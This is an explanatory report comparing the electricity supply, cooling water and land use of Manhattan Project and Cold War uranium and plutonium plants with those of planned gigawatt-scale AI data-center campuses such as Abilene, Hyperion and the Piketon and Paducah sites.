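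No utility had two gigawatts to spare, so fifteen utilities formed a joint company, the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation, on October 1, 1952. Two weeks later it signed a 25-year agreement with the AEC. The company built two coal-fired stations, the 1,086-megawatt Kyger Creek at Cheshire, Ohio, and the 1,304-megawatt Clifty Creek at Madison, Indiana. Both started operating in 1955 and were then the largest power stations private industry had built. Together they burned about 7.5 million tons of coal a year.

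Their combined 2,390 megawatts exceeded Portsmouth's peak by 14 percent. Kyger Creek had five units of 217 megawatts each, so the system could lose one and still meet the full load. With two out, it would fall about 145 megawatts short. The AEC was covered for that shortfall too, because the utilities that owned the company had also signed agreements to ensure its supply.

A network of 705 circuit miles of high-voltage line connected the stations to each other, to Portsmouth and to neighboring utilities. At the plant, two switchyards could provide up to 2,200 megawatts. One stepped power down from four 330,000-volt lines to 13,800 volts for the largest process building, according to the PORTS Virtual Museum's *X-533 Electrical Switchyard*. Designers estimated the building's process load at 950 megawatts, nearly five times what the Army had planned for all of Y-12.

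Paducah grew even larger. Its demand peaked at 3,040 megawatts, possibly after equipment upgrades in the 1970s, but its supply was on a gigawatt scale from the start. The TVA built the Shawnee coal plant next door, with ten units totaling about 1,750 megawatts, the first of which started in 1953. A group of private utilities built another station of about 1,100 megawatts across the Ohio River at Joppa, Illinois.

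These arrangements left utilities exposed to losses when enrichment ended. Portsmouth stopped enriching uranium in 2001, and the government's power agreement with the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation ended in April 2003. The stations' output now goes to the company's owners and their affiliates under a contract that runs to 2040. Indiana Michigan Power, which supplies New Carlisle, is entitled to 7.85 percent, or about 188 megawatts of the original capacity. At Paducah, USEC, which leased and ran the plant, stopped buying TVA power at the end of May 2013. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy estimated the utility's lost revenue at almost $600 million. The 2026 pledge's promise to pay for unused power is meant to keep other customers from bearing such losses.

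### The plan for Piketon

In 2026 the Department of Energy announced AI campuses for both sites.

| | Portsmouth (Piketon, Ohio) | Paducah, Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Peak load of the enrichment plant | 2,100 MW | 3,040 MW |
| Planned AI campus | 10 GW, of which 8 GW is IT power | 1.8 GW |
| Planned gas generation | 9.2 GW | 2 GW |
| Planned schedule | First 800 MW in 2028, last phase in 2032 | Complete in 2031 |
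| Status in late 2026 | Early grading, no foundations | Developer chosen, power agreement subject to state approval |

Piketon would draw almost five times as much power as the plant it replaces. Its 17 buildings would average 472 megawatts of IT power each, based on figures from SB Energy's securities filing reported in *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026). That is about four and a half times the IT power of a building at Abilene.

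The first 800 megawatts would come mainly from the existing grid. Later phases need new power plants and lines, and three organizations are responsible for different parts of the work. SB Energy would build the data centers, and Pike County (2026) treats the on-site substations as part of that project. AEP Ohio would build the transmission lines at SB Energy's expense. An affiliate of SoftBank, SB Energy's parent, is developing the gas plants. At K-25 the Army controlled both the power station and the plant that depended on it, so it could speed up or delay them together. SB Energy does not have that control, so a building at Piketon could be ready before its electricity is.

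The transmission plan costs $4.2 billion and includes new 765,000-volt lines and four substations, according to the Department of Energy (2026). AEP Ohio (2026) expects power to begin flowing in 2029, a year after the first data centers are due. A 765,000-volt line can move six times as much energy as a 345,000-volt one (AEP Ohio, 2026). The higher voltage accounts for a factor of almost five, because the power a long line can carry rises with the square of the voltage. One of the two planned lines would run from a new station called Baku to Gavin, a power station beside Kyger Creek. The AI campus would therefore get its power from the same stretch of the Ohio River that supplied Portsmouth in 1955. In November the parties filed a settlement on the line, with conditions that include a study by PJM, the regional grid operator.

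The gas plants are less certain. Cape Fear Advisors found three possible projects in the public record as of November:

- A 1.77-gigawatt plant was before Ohio's power siting board, with a staff report due on December 5 and hearings on December 10 and January 6.
- A 5-gigawatt plant had only reached the stage before a formal application.
- A third, of about 3.5 gigawatts, appeared only in a PJM filing.

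They add up to about 10.3 gigawatts, not the 9.2 in SB Energy's filing, and SB Energy has not explained how the two sets of figures relate. A company jointly owned by the US Department of Commerce and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation would own the 9.2 gigawatts of plants. SB Energy says it has no agreement, binding or otherwise, with any government body about funding or building them. In November SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge to step back from reservations for power equipment, though SB Energy still says it has access to turbines that fit its schedule.

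The fuel supply is also unresolved. At full output, 9.2 gigawatts of efficient gas plants would burn about 1.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day. Salley found a proposal in state records for a 33-mile pipeline, but nobody had filed an application to build it by mid-November, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

The full campus probably cannot run without the gas plants. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) argues that PJM lacks the generating capacity to supply the whole load. The first phase has better prospects because it needs only about 8 percent of the power planned for the whole campus and can use existing lines. SB Energy told Forster in November that it was beginning to grade a limited area and would start building this phase before the end of the year. A federal permit for work in streams and wetlands was still pending after the company changed its project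 area.

### The plan for Paducah

Paducah's plan is newer and smaller. In July 2026 the department selected Brookfield, a large investment firm, to develop a $100 billion, 1.8-gigawatt campus on the government's land, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). NextEra Energy, a power company, would build and own 2 gigawatts of gas generation and 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The announcement does not specify whether the 1.8 gigawatts is IT power or facility power. If it is facility power, the gas capacity would exceed it by 11 percent, close to the 14 percent margin at Portsmouth in the 1950s. If it is IT power, cooling and losses could use up the margin, and the campus would then need the batteries or the grid at peak demand.

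The batteries are rated to deliver up to 2.6 gigawatts, but the rating does not indicate how long they can sustain that output. They could immediately replace the output of a failed turbine, and perhaps power the whole campus for some hours, but they do not generate electricity. NextEra would send surplus power to the regional grid.

An AI campus at Paducah with 1.8 gigawatts of IT power would need less power than the enrichment plant did. Even at a peak PUE of 1.4, the campus would need 2.5 gigawatts, about five-sixths of the enrichment plant's peak.

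### How much the old power lines explain

SB Energy attributes its choice of Piketon partly to the old plant. In its securities filing, the company describes the campus as on the site of "a retired large industrial load", where transmission capacity is available "in part because of the retirement" of the plant.

The campus inherits mostly transmission equipment from the Portsmouth plant. Other utilities have a claim on the output of the Kyger Creek and Clifty Creek power plants until 2040, and contractors have removed one of Portsmouth's two large switchyards. The other was still there in 2019, with five 345,000-volt lines and a total design capacity of 4,860 megawatts, according to *PORTS Site Assets* (2019), a site summary by the Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative, a redevelopment group. But that switchyard had only 24 outgoing distribution circuits of about 12 megawatts each, or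 about 288 megawatts in all, so even the first phase of the campus would need new transformers and cables. AEP also has a substation in the northwest of the site that connects to its 765,000-volt network, the strongest in the region.

Design capacity is a poor measure of what a new customer can use, because a grid operator has to keep spare capacity in case a line fails, other customers share the same network, and somebody has to generate the power. Even if all 4,860 megawatts were available, they would cover less than half of a 10-gigawatt campus. The old lines are part of the reason SB Energy can plan to open 800 megawatts in 2028, before AEP finishes the new ones. For the other 9 gigawatts or so, the plan relies on new gas plants and new lines.

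Federal land explains the choice of Piketon less well than the announcements imply, because SB Energy expects a substantial majority of the buildings to stand on private property. Being close to AEP's substation and the old plant's power lines better explains why a developer would buy the neighboring farms.

At Paducah, by contrast, 3,550 acres of federal land and a government eager to lease it seem to have mattered more than the old power connections, though some transmission lines around Shawnee may still be useful. The enrichment plant had four switchyards that could support up to 3,000 megawatts, but the cleanup needs only about 12 megawatts, so the Department of Energy has taken the last switchyard offline and moved the site to a new TVA substation. The Joppa station closed in 2022. Kentucky's utility regulators must approve the campus's power agreement, and they have no authority over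 the TVA, so Brookfield probably intends to buy power through a different utility from the one that supplied the old plant.

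## Removing the heat

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a uranium enrichment plant or a data center comes out as heat. In principle, separating a kilogram of uranium-235 from natural uranium takes only about 50 kilojoules, less than it takes to boil a cup of water. K-25 and Y-12 used vastly more, and practically all of it warmed gas, pumps and magnet coils.

New Carlisle probably gives off an average of 750 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, close to the combined 750 megawatts that wartime Hanford's three reactors were designed to produce. Water use varies widely because the plants remove heat in different ways. Hanford warmed river water and returned it to the river, K-25 evaporated water in cooling towers, and some AI campuses use fans to blow the heat into the air.

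### Hanford's river water

DuPont first planned to cool the reactors with helium. It dropped the idea because high-pressure gas might leak and large blowers would be hard to obtain quickly, according to the Manhattan District's volume on Hanford's design. The first water-cooled design would have recirculated the water through a cooling tower, much as some data centers do now. Engineers preferred this to a single pass of river water because a single pass might take a large fraction of a river's flow, minerals in the water would leave scale inside the reactor, and a leaking fuel can would contaminate the river.

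Once the Army had chosen a site on the Columbia, the engineers switched to single-pass cooling. The river's flow there averages roughly 3,400 cubic meters a second, and the three reactors together needed 5.7, or less than 0.2 percent. Water treatment could limit mineral scale, but contamination remained a risk, which the engineers accepted because the single-pass system was much simpler.

At B Reactor, the water took this route:

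1. Ten pumps on the riverbank, each with a capacity of 10,500 gallons a minute, lifted the water against 180 feet of head (the equivalent of raising it 180 feet), according to ASCE's *Hanford B Reactor*, a page by the American Society of Civil Engineers.
2. The water entered a 25-million-gallon reservoir. Operators kept 15 million gallons of this as an emergency reserve.
3. At the filter plant, chemicals made the silt clump together and settle. The water then drained through beds of anthracite, sand and gravel.
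4. A second set of pumps drove the clean water into the reactor at a pressure of about 370 pounds per square inch. It flowed through 2,004 aluminum tubes, in the narrow gap between each tube and the canned uranium inside it.
5. The hot water ran through a concrete pipe to a retention basin and stayed there for three to four hours while short-lived radioactive material decayed, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Hanford 100-B Area Model*.
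6. The water returned to the Columbia.

The pumps on the riverbank could deliver 105,000 gallons a minute, but the reactor took only 30,000. Much of the difference was spare capacity. The rest supplied boilers, steam condensers, other equipment and the chemical separation plants.

The water's temperature rise follows from the reactor's heat output and the flow:

temperature rise = heat per second ÷ (mass flow × specific heat)

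At 250 megawatts, water flowing at 30,000 gallons a minute (1,893 kilograms a second) warmed by about 32°C (57°F) as it crossed the reactor. Warming a kilogram of water by 1°C takes about 4,186 joules, so the rise was 250,000,000 ÷ (1,893 × 4,186). The crossing took about two seconds. The initial flow was about 27,000 gallons a minute, according to the National Park Service's *Hanford*, a tour of B Reactor. At that flow, the rise at full power would have been 35°C.

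The Department of Energy has published two different cooling-water flows for B Reactor in nearly identical passages. OSTI's *Hanford Reactors*, from the department's technical information office, gives 30,000 gallons a minute, while another Department of Energy history gives 75,000. The lower figure matches the Army's records. It also fits the design better, because at 75,000 gallons a minute the water would have warmed by less than 13°C and stayed far below the temperature limit that constrained the reactors. The higher figure is close to the flows that engineers planned for Hanford in the 1950s, when they enlarged the water plants to raise the reactors' power.

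The Army limited the water leaving the hottest tube to 65°C, partly to stay safely below boiling and partly because hotter water corroded aluminum. Water warmed by an average of 32°C as it passed through the reactor, but the tube at the center produced about twice as much heat as the average tube. If the central tube had received only an equal share of the water, that water would have warmed by 63°C and exceeded the limit unless the river was almost freezing. Operators could even out the heat by placing neutron-absorbing slugs among the uranium in the central tubes, a practice they called poisoning.

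Summer made the problem worse because warmer river water could absorb less heat before reaching the limit. D and F Reactors therefore had refrigeration plants to chill the water for their central tubes. F's plant had a capacity of about 10,000 tons of refrigeration, where one ton is the cooling provided by melting a ton of ice a day. That capacity equals 35 megawatts of heat removal, or 14 percent of the reactor's output. B, the first reactor, had no refrigeration plant because installing one would have delayed the reactor.

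Water absorbs neutrons, and too much of it would have stopped the chain reaction, so engineers had to keep the gap around the uranium narrow and the water moving fast. In a gap that small, even a thin film of deposits could slow heat transfer, which is why river water that looked clean needed a filter plant.

Some of the treatment equipment turned out to be unnecessary. DuPont built a plant at the D reactor to remove dissolved minerals and equipment at all three reactors to remove dissolved gases. The Manhattan District reported that by the end of 1946 operators were using neither and had come to think that removing oxygen did more harm than good. DuPont had ordered the equipment before anyone knew how the tubes would corrode, and too little treatment could have ruined a reactor.

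The steam-driven backup pumps ran constantly at partial load. Each worked in series with an electric pump, and heavy flywheels on the electric motors kept those pumps turning for the seconds it took the steam pumps to speed up. If both kinds failed, the two elevated emergency tanks could cool the reactor for two hours, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

Hanford's cooling used little electricity for the heat it removed. The connected load of the water pumps was roughly 8 percent of the reactors' heat output. The equivalent overhead at an AI campus is 20 to 40 percent of IT power, though that includes electrical losses as well as cooling. Because Hanford had a large, cold river, it only had to pump water, not refrigerate it, except for the summer chilling at D and F.

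### Cooling towers at Oak Ridge

K-25's heat came mainly from pumps compressing uranium hexafluoride gas. Each of the plant's 2,892 stages had a cooler that removed this heat and kept the gas at a constant temperature. According to the K-25 History Center's *Cooling Systems*, the plant used a fluorocarbon coolant that would not react with the gas if it leaked. Water would have been dangerous because it reacts violently with uranium hexafluoride, releasing hydrogen fluoride.

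The fluorocarbon circulated between the process equipment and heat exchangers in the basement, where it passed its heat to a separate loop of water. Pumps sent the warm water to cooling towers, where it trickled over a large surface while air moved past. A small part of the water evaporated, which cooled the rest before it collected in a basin and returned to the plant. The water came from Poplar Creek, and operators added softeners, corrosion inhibitors and chemicals to kill algae.

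The system handled 170 million gallons of water a day, which the K-25 History Center compares to the supply of a city of five million. This comparison greatly overstates the plant's demand on the creek, because the same water went around again and again. The Manhattan District estimated K-25's design load at 193 megawatts. If the towers had removed all of that heat by evaporation, they would have lost 1.8 million gallons a day, about 1 percent of the water in circulation. (The 193-megawatt estimate also helps explain why K-25's power station was so large.)

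K-25's pumps moved more water than all three Hanford reactors used, to remove about a quarter of the heat. By the temperature formula, 193 megawatts would warm 170 million gallons of water a day by only 6°C, compared with 32°C at Hanford. The large flow also helped the plant hold its gas at a steady temperature, because it kept the water's temperature rise small. Since the water was reused, the large flow required pumping power but little extra water from the creek.

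At Y-12, oil circulated through the magnet coils and carried their heat to water. The plant had to remove at most 200 megawatts of heat, the amount of power the Army planned to supply. Removing all of that heat by evaporation would have taken about 1.9 million gallons of water a day, similar to the amount for K-25 at its design load.

The Portsmouth enrichment plant in Ohio later used K-25's arrangement on a gigawatt scale. Its coolant, Freon-114, boiled as it absorbed heat from the process and condensed as it passed that heat to water, according to the PORTS Virtual Museum's *X-626 Recirculating Water Pump House and Cooling Tower*. Removing the heat from the plant's peak load of 2,100 megawatts entirely by evaporation would have taken 20 million gallons of water a day, twice as much as a one-gigawatt AI campus could evaporate.

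### From the chip to the open air

The X-10 pilot reactor at Oak Ridge was designed to produce one megawatt, and fans could cool it with air. Hanford's reactors each produced 250 megawatts and needed water cooling. Data centers have gone through a similar change as their racks have grown hotter. Fans and air conditioners can cool an ordinary 10-kilowatt rack, but not the 100-kilowatt racks now used for AI.

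Air is a poor coolant at that density because it holds so little heat. Removing 100 kilowatts with a temperature rise of 15°C takes about 5.5 cubic meters of air a second, but only 1.6 liters of water, a volume almost 3,500 times smaller.

Each of the 2,004 tubes in a Hanford reactor produced an average of 125 kilowatts, about the same as one such rack. The reactor's graphite block measured roughly 36 by 36 by 28 feet, so it produced about 240 kilowatts per cubic meter. The rack takes up a little over one cubic meter and gives off about 100 kilowatts. The reactor therefore produced only about two and a half times as much heat per cubic meter, but its heat was much harder to deal with because it continued after shutdown and the cooling water became radioactive.

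In a liquid-cooled rack, a metal block called a cold plate sits on each chip. Coolant flows through channels inside the plate, absorbs the chip's heat and leaves the rack. A heat exchanger then passes the heat to a second loop, the facility water, which carries it out of the computer room. The coolant next to the chips has to be very clean because deposits in the narrow channels would reduce cooling where the heat is greatest. Hanford filtered its river water for much the same reason. The two loops are kept separate because a small sealed loop is easier to keep clean than the pipes of a whole building.

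The facility water then has to lose its heat outdoors. Epoch AI describes two common ways, both of which use a chiller, which is a large refrigerator. The chiller's refrigerant absorbs heat from the facility water as it evaporates at low pressure. A compressor squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than the surroundings and can release that heat.

A water-cooled chiller passes the heat to another loop of water, which runs to a cooling tower and partly evaporates, as at K-25. An air-cooled chiller uses fans to pull outdoor air across the hot refrigerant coils and evaporates no water. Evaporation helps in hot weather because it can cool water below the air temperature, especially when the air is dry. A system without evaporation needs a compressor to do that. If the chips can tolerate warmer water, though, a plain radiator with fans may be enough for much of the year.

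With high-density racks, this equipment has to go outside because it needs so much air. Removing the heat of a 147-megawatt Abilene building with air that warms by 15°C would take about 8,000 cubic meters of air a second, enough to fill three Olympic swimming pools. A building with the same floor area but ordinary racks might use a tenth of the power and could blow its warm air out through the walls. A building full of 100-kilowatt racks produces ten times the heat with the same wall area, so its fans have to go on the roof or in rows alongside, where fresh air can reach them and the hot air can escape upward.

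Abilene has rows of air-cooled chillers, each with 24 fans. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin has air-cooled condensers, which Epoch AI at first mistook for cooling towers when estimating the site's power from its cooling equipment. Google uses cooling towers at its data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

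### How much water a gigawatt can evaporate

Evaporating a kilogram of water at the temperatures in a cooling tower absorbs about 2.4 million joules. One gigawatt sustained for a day is 86.4 trillion joules. Removing that much heat entirely by evaporation would take 36 million kilograms of water a day, or 36,000 cubic meters (9.5 million gallons). At the usual American rate of about 82 gallons per person per day, 116,000 people use that much water at home.

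That is an upper limit for a gigawatt of heat, because some of the heat in a cooling tower warms the air directly instead of evaporating water, particularly in cold weather. If a campus with a gigawatt of facility capacity uses 60 to 80 percent of it on average, the limit falls to between 5.7 and 7.6 million gallons a day.

Towers also need more water than they evaporate. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain some of the concentrated water and replace it with fresh water. If they drain one gallon for every three that evaporate, a common ratio, a tower that evaporates 9.5 million gallons has to draw about 12.7 million.

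If it used cooling towers instead of air-cooled chillers, the finished Abilene campus could evaporate 6.8 to 9.1 million gallons of water a day at its likely average power draw. That is nearly as much as all the homes in the city of Abilene would use at the typical American rate. The city has about 130,000 people and is in a dry part of Texas. With air-cooled chillers, the campus needs water to fill its sealed loops and replace leaks, and for ordinary uses such as toilets and landscaping.

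Saving water this way takes more electricity. By Epoch AI's estimates, each Abilene building, at a peak PUE of 1.4, needs about 42 megawatts of capacity on top of its IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, it would need 21 megawatts. Across eight buildings the difference is about 170 megawatts, more than half of Oak Ridge's peak load in 1945. Part of that gap comes from differences in electrical equipment and operating practice, but Epoch AI finds that air cooling generally has a higher peak PUE than evaporative cooling. Developers therefore have a reason to choose cooling towers where power is scarce and chillers where water is.

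Companies often describe their cooling as "closed-loop", but water use depends on how the heat finally leaves the site. K-25's fluorocarbon coolant circulated in a closed loop, yet the plant still evaporated water because the loop passed its heat to a tower. The same can be true of the coolant in an AI rack.

### Water drawn and water consumed

Withdrawal is the amount of water a plant takes from a river, well or public supply. Consumption is the part it does not return, usually because it evaporates. Circulation is the flow through the equipment, and a plant that reuses its water can circulate many times what it withdraws. The table compares all three in millions of gallons a day. The tower figures assume that evaporation removes all the heat and that operators drain one gallon for every three evaporated.

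| Plant | Heat (MW) | Circulated | Withdrawn | Consumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, three reactors | 750 | 130 | 130 | Little on site |
| K-25 at design load | 193 | 170 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Google Omaha, one building at full capacity | 210 | 208 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| One-gigawatt campus with towers | 1,000 | 980 | 12.7 | 9.5 |
| One-gigawatt campus with air-cooled chillers | 1,000 | Sealed loop | Almost none | Almost none |

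Only the circulation figures for the first three plants come from records. A permit gives the flow in Google's Omaha building as 144,480 gallons a minute, almost five times what a Hanford reactor used. Although the building's cooling capacity is smaller than the reactor's heat output, it needs more flow because its water warms by less than 6°C on each pass. These flows don't show how much water each site uses, since the building circulates more than the whole wartime plutonium works did but withdraws about a fiftieth as much.

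Hanford withdrew so much water because warming water by 32°C absorbs only about an eighteenth as much heat as evaporating it. With cooling towers, its reactors could have withdrawn about 9.5 million gallons a day instead of 130 million, but they would have consumed about 7 million of that. Hanford's single-pass system returned nearly all the water to the river, although some of the added heat was then lost through evaporation downstream.

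The Columbia also received the heat and whatever radioactivity had not decayed in the basin. At the river's average flow, 750 megawatts would warm it by about 0.05°C once fully mixed, though the warming was greater near the outlets. Operators added lime to neutralize the water, partly to protect fish, and in 1945 the site opened a laboratory to study how the discharge affected fish. An AI campus beside a large river could use the same method, but Epoch AI notes that hot discharges can harm wildlife and that the Clean Water Act regulates them.

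Epoch AI estimates that all US data centers directly used 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, about 0.05% of what agriculture used. But a single campus that evaporated 9.5 million gallons a day would use 3.5 billion gallons a year, a fifth of that data center total. Whether AI becomes a large user of water therefore depends heavily on how many of the new gigawatt sites have cooling towers. One such campus could also strain the local supply, because a town's wells or treatment plant may have only a few million gallons a day to spare.

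A campus with dry cooling can still cause water use at the power plant that supplies it. A combined-cycle gas plant with cooling towers typically evaporates about 200 gallons for each megawatt-hour it generates. Supplying a steady gigawatt would therefore take 4.8 million gallons a day, half the upper limit for cooling the campus itself. Gas turbines without a steam stage use much less water, but they burn more fuel and lose most of its energy through the exhaust stack. A gigawatt campus with its own turbines, at 40 percent efficiency, would give off 2.5 gigawatts of heat in all, more than three times the design output of Hanford's reactors.

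## Land and buildings

The Army controlled about 670 square miles at Hanford and 92 at Oak Ridge. It needed most of this land to keep people away from its plants. The Stargate campus at Abilene covers 1.4 square miles, although its planned capacity is about four times Oak Ridge's wartime peak load. Building size explains little of the difference in land, since K-25's main building had more floor space than all eight buildings planned for Abilene combined.

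### Land, ground covered and floor space

The table gives the land each owner acquired or controlled, the ground area the buildings cover, and their floor area, which is larger than the ground area where a building has several stories. A square mile is 640 acres, and an acre is 43,560 square feet.

| Site | Land (acres) | Ground under buildings (acres) | Floor area (million sq ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
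| Hanford | 428,200 | 554 scattered buildings | No overall figure |
| Clinton Engineer Works | 58,900 | Several plants and a town | No overall figure |
| K-25 main building | Part of Clinton | 38 to 44 | 5.26 |
| Stargate Abilene | 875 | Up to 92 | About 4, as planned |
| Hyperion, as planned | About 3,650 | Up to 230 | Nearly 10 |

History Associates' *History of the Production Complex* (1987), a study of how the government chose its nuclear sites, gives almost the same totals for the two wartime reservations. It describes Hanford as a rough circle, 37 miles from north to south and 26 from east to west. Hanford's total is for land the Army controlled, including some it only leased.

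The 875-acre figure for Abilene comes from Epoch AI's 2025 account of the site. Crusoe, the site's developer, gave the floor area when it announced the eight-building plan that year. The figures for the ground covered by buildings at the two AI campuses are upper limits because they assume every building has one story.

Hyperion has grown since Meta announced it in December 2024. The first plan was for 4 million square feet on 2,250 acres (Office of the Governor of Louisiana, *Landry Says Investment ‘A Game Changer for Our State’*). The current plan is for nearly 10 million square feet and 5 gigawatts of IT capacity (Louisiana Economic Development, *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*). Goldman (2026), in *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size*, reported that Meta had bought roughly 1,400 adjacent acres, which would bring the total to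 about 3,650. McCarty (2026), in *Meta's Richland Parish Data Center Just Grew From A $10B Project*, put the total at more than 3,200 acres in July. Even 3,650 acres is only a quarter of Manhattan's land area of about 14,600 acres, although McCarty called the site bigger than Manhattan.

Other campuses vary widely in size. Amazon started its New Carlisle campus on about 1,200 acres of farmland. Colossus 2 began in an existing warehouse of about a million square feet. Crusoe plans a gigawatt-scale campus at Childress, Texas, on only 269 acres (109 hectares), according to ServerNews' *Crusoe и Lancium построят в Техасе очередной гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД* (2026).

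### How big K-25 was

Published sizes for K-25's main building differ by a factor of three. The Department of Energy's *K-25 West Wing Demolition Completed* gives 1.64 million square feet and a footprint of about 40 acres, while Army records give 5.26 million square feet.

The smaller figure, 1.64 million square feet, is ground area, and the larger, 5.26 million, is floor area. The ground area equals 38 acres, close to the footprint in the same announcement. The building had four levels, so a floor area a little over three times the ground area is plausible if some levels did not extend across the whole building. The building's volume of 97.5 million cubic feet supports this reading. Dividing it by the ground area gives a height of 59 feet, about right for four industrial stories. If the building had covered 5.26 million square feet of ground, it would have been only 19 feet tall.

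Sources differ on the size of K-25's footprint. The Department of Energy has also given it as 44 acres, and Stan Norris, who has written about the project's history, gave 43 in a comment on Wellerstein's *Inside K-25* (2013). Norris wrote that each side of the U-shaped building was 2,450 feet long and 400 feet wide. Two sides of that size would cover 45 acres even without the section joining them, so his dimensions must be rounded up. K-25 consisted of 54 connected buildings, and the remaining disagreement may depend on whether a source counts the narrow spaces between them.

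K-25 was the largest building in the world by volume at the time, exceeding the Pentagon's total of about 77 million cubic feet. The Pentagon has more floor space, about 6.6 million square feet.

All the buildings that the Department of Energy demolished on the K-25 site had a much larger total floor area, 13 million square feet, which includes the enrichment plants that the government added after the war. Even Hyperion's current plan has less floor space.

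### Why the atomic sites were so large

The first plan was to put all the Manhattan Project's plants in Tennessee. In June 1942 the scientists and officials then in charge estimated that they needed 200 square miles, with ridges between the plants so that an explosion at one would not damage the others. A plutonium reactor accounted for half of this land, because they wanted two to four miles of empty ground around it. Colonel James Marshall, the Army officer responsible for buying the site, delayed the purchase partly because he was not sure the reactor needed so much space.

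DuPont, which was to build the reactor, thought even four miles was too little. Its engineers feared an explosion that would send a lethal cloud over Knoxville, about 20 miles away. General Groves worried more about the region's war factories, and he agreed to move the large reactors elsewhere. Oak Ridge kept only the small X-10 pilot reactor. The reservation ended up covering 92 square miles, slightly less than half the original estimate.

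On December 14, 1942, DuPont and Groves's deputies agreed on rules for the new site. Most came from reactor engineers at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago:

- The site needed room for six reactor areas, at least a mile apart.
- It also needed four areas for chemical separation, which the engineers considered even more hazardous. Each had to be at least four miles from the others and from the reactors.
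- No town of more than 1,000 people could be within 20 miles.
- Main highways, railroads and the workers' village had to be at least 10 miles from the hazardous area.
- A river had to supply at least 25,000 gallons of clean, cool water a minute.
- At least 100 megawatts of electricity had to be available nearby, because metal was too scarce for long transmission lines.

These distances determined the size of the site. If the plants occupy a circle 10 miles across, with 10 miles of empty land on every side, the whole site is a circle 30 miles across, with an area of π × 15², or 707 square miles. This matches the engineers' estimate of about 700. The plants' circle covers only 79 square miles, so almost nine-tenths of the land was meant to be empty. The engineers also wanted to ban homes from an area of 44 by 48 miles, more than 2,100 square miles, but the Army took control of less than a third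 of that.

The engineers' rules allowed for six reactors when the plan called for two, and DuPont built three during the war. The engineers greatly underestimated the water needed, since B Reactor alone took 30,000 gallons a minute. This mistake could have been serious on a smaller river, but the Columbia had far more water than the plant could use.

The list also included instructions to displace no more people than necessary and to avoid farmland if possible. Eighty-eight percent of the Hanford site was sagebrush where sheep grazed, and governments already owned more than a third of it.

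After the war, a safety committee of the Atomic Energy Commission set a formula for the size of the empty zone around a reactor. The zone's radius in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts, so a 250-megawatt reactor needed a radius of five miles. Because the area of a circle rises with the square of its radius, doubling a reactor's power doubled the land it needed. The formula in effect limited any site to about 1.2 watts of reactor heat per square meter, however large the reactor was.

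Enrichment plants needed no such zone, and the commission's later sites were much smaller. It acquired about 5,000 acres for Paducah, a twelfth of the area of the Clinton reservation, although the plant's electrical load eventually reached ten times Oak Ridge's wartime peak. By 1950 the commission also wanted existing communities nearby so that it would not have to run another town. For the Portsmouth plant in Ohio, History Associates reports that the commission originally bought 64,000 acres and reduced the site to 3,700 in 1953. The first figure is probably a typing error for 6,400, since 64,000 acres would have made the site larger than the whole Clinton reservation.

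### What sets the size of an AI campus

The computers themselves need very little land. An NVIDIA rack using 100 kilowatts takes up about half a square meter of floor. With a peak PUE of 1.4, Abilene's planned 1.2 gigawatts would leave about 860 megawatts for IT equipment, of which AI servers would use about 750. That is enough for 7,500 racks, which would fit on less than an acre if they needed no space between them.

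Each rack needs an aisle for technicians, along with pipes, cables, network equipment and electrical gear. Because of these, less than one acre of racks requires as much as 92 acres of buildings. Outside the buildings, the campus needs rows of chillers, substations, backup generators or a gas plant, roads, drainage ponds, and space for contractors to store materials. Roughly nine-tenths of the Abilene campus has no data center building on it.

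Developers have little reason to economize on rural land. Epoch AI puts the cost of Abilene's buildings and IT equipment at $32 billion. At $50,000 an acre, a high price for farmland in most of Texas, 875 acres would cost $44 million, or 0.14 percent of that. Running out of room would cost far more, because the company would have to find another site with a gigawatt of power and get it approved. Epoch AI notes that one large site needs regulatory approval only once, rather than once for each of several smaller sites.

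Meta used spare land at its Hyperion site and then bought more. Its planned floor area grew by a factor of 2.5, but its land by a factor of only 1.6.

AI campuses can also be built where land is cheap because they do not need to be close to their users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model may need 10 seconds to write a thousand-word answer. It thinks access to power largely decides where a campus goes, and that the slope of the ground and federal ownership of land matter much less.

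### Power per unit of land

A site's power density is its power divided by its area. Abilene's planned 1.2 gigawatts on 875 acres (3.54 million square meters) comes to 339 watts per square meter. The table applies the same calculation to several boundaries, using peak load or capacity for each.

| Site and boundary | Power (MW) | Land (acres) | Watts per square meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton Engineer Works | 298 | 58,900 | 1.3 |
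| K-25, main plant area | 80 | 130 | 150 |
| K-25, main building only | 80 | 44 | 450 |
| Portsmouth, whole site | 2,100 | 3,700 | 140 |
| Paducah, whole site | 3,040 | 3,550 | 210 |
| Paducah, plant area | 3,040 | 750 | 1,000 |
| New Carlisle, whole site | 1,240 | 1,200 | 260 |
| Abilene, whole site | 1,200 | 875 | 340 |
| Abilene, buildings only | 1,200 | 92 | 3,200 |
| Hyperion, as planned | 6,000 | 3,650 | 410 |
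| Childress, as planned | 1,000 | 269 | 920 |

The 80 megawatts for K-25 is the load the Army expected for December 1945. The figure for Hyperion is its planned IT power plus 20 percent for cooling and losses. Hanford ranks last in power per square meter of land, whether measured by electrical load or by heat. Averaged over the whole site, the connected load of its reactor areas was 0.05 watts per square meter, and the heat from its reactors was 0.4 watts per square meter.

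Abilene's power density appears to be about 270 times that of wartime Oak Ridge, but most of this gap depends on where the boundary is drawn. The Oak Ridge figure, about 1 watt per square meter, covers the whole Clinton reservation, which included a town, wooded ridges and empty valleys. Counting only the ground under K-25's main building raises it to 450, which is higher than Abilene's. That comparison would be unfair to Abilene, whose 875 acres include a good deal of open land.

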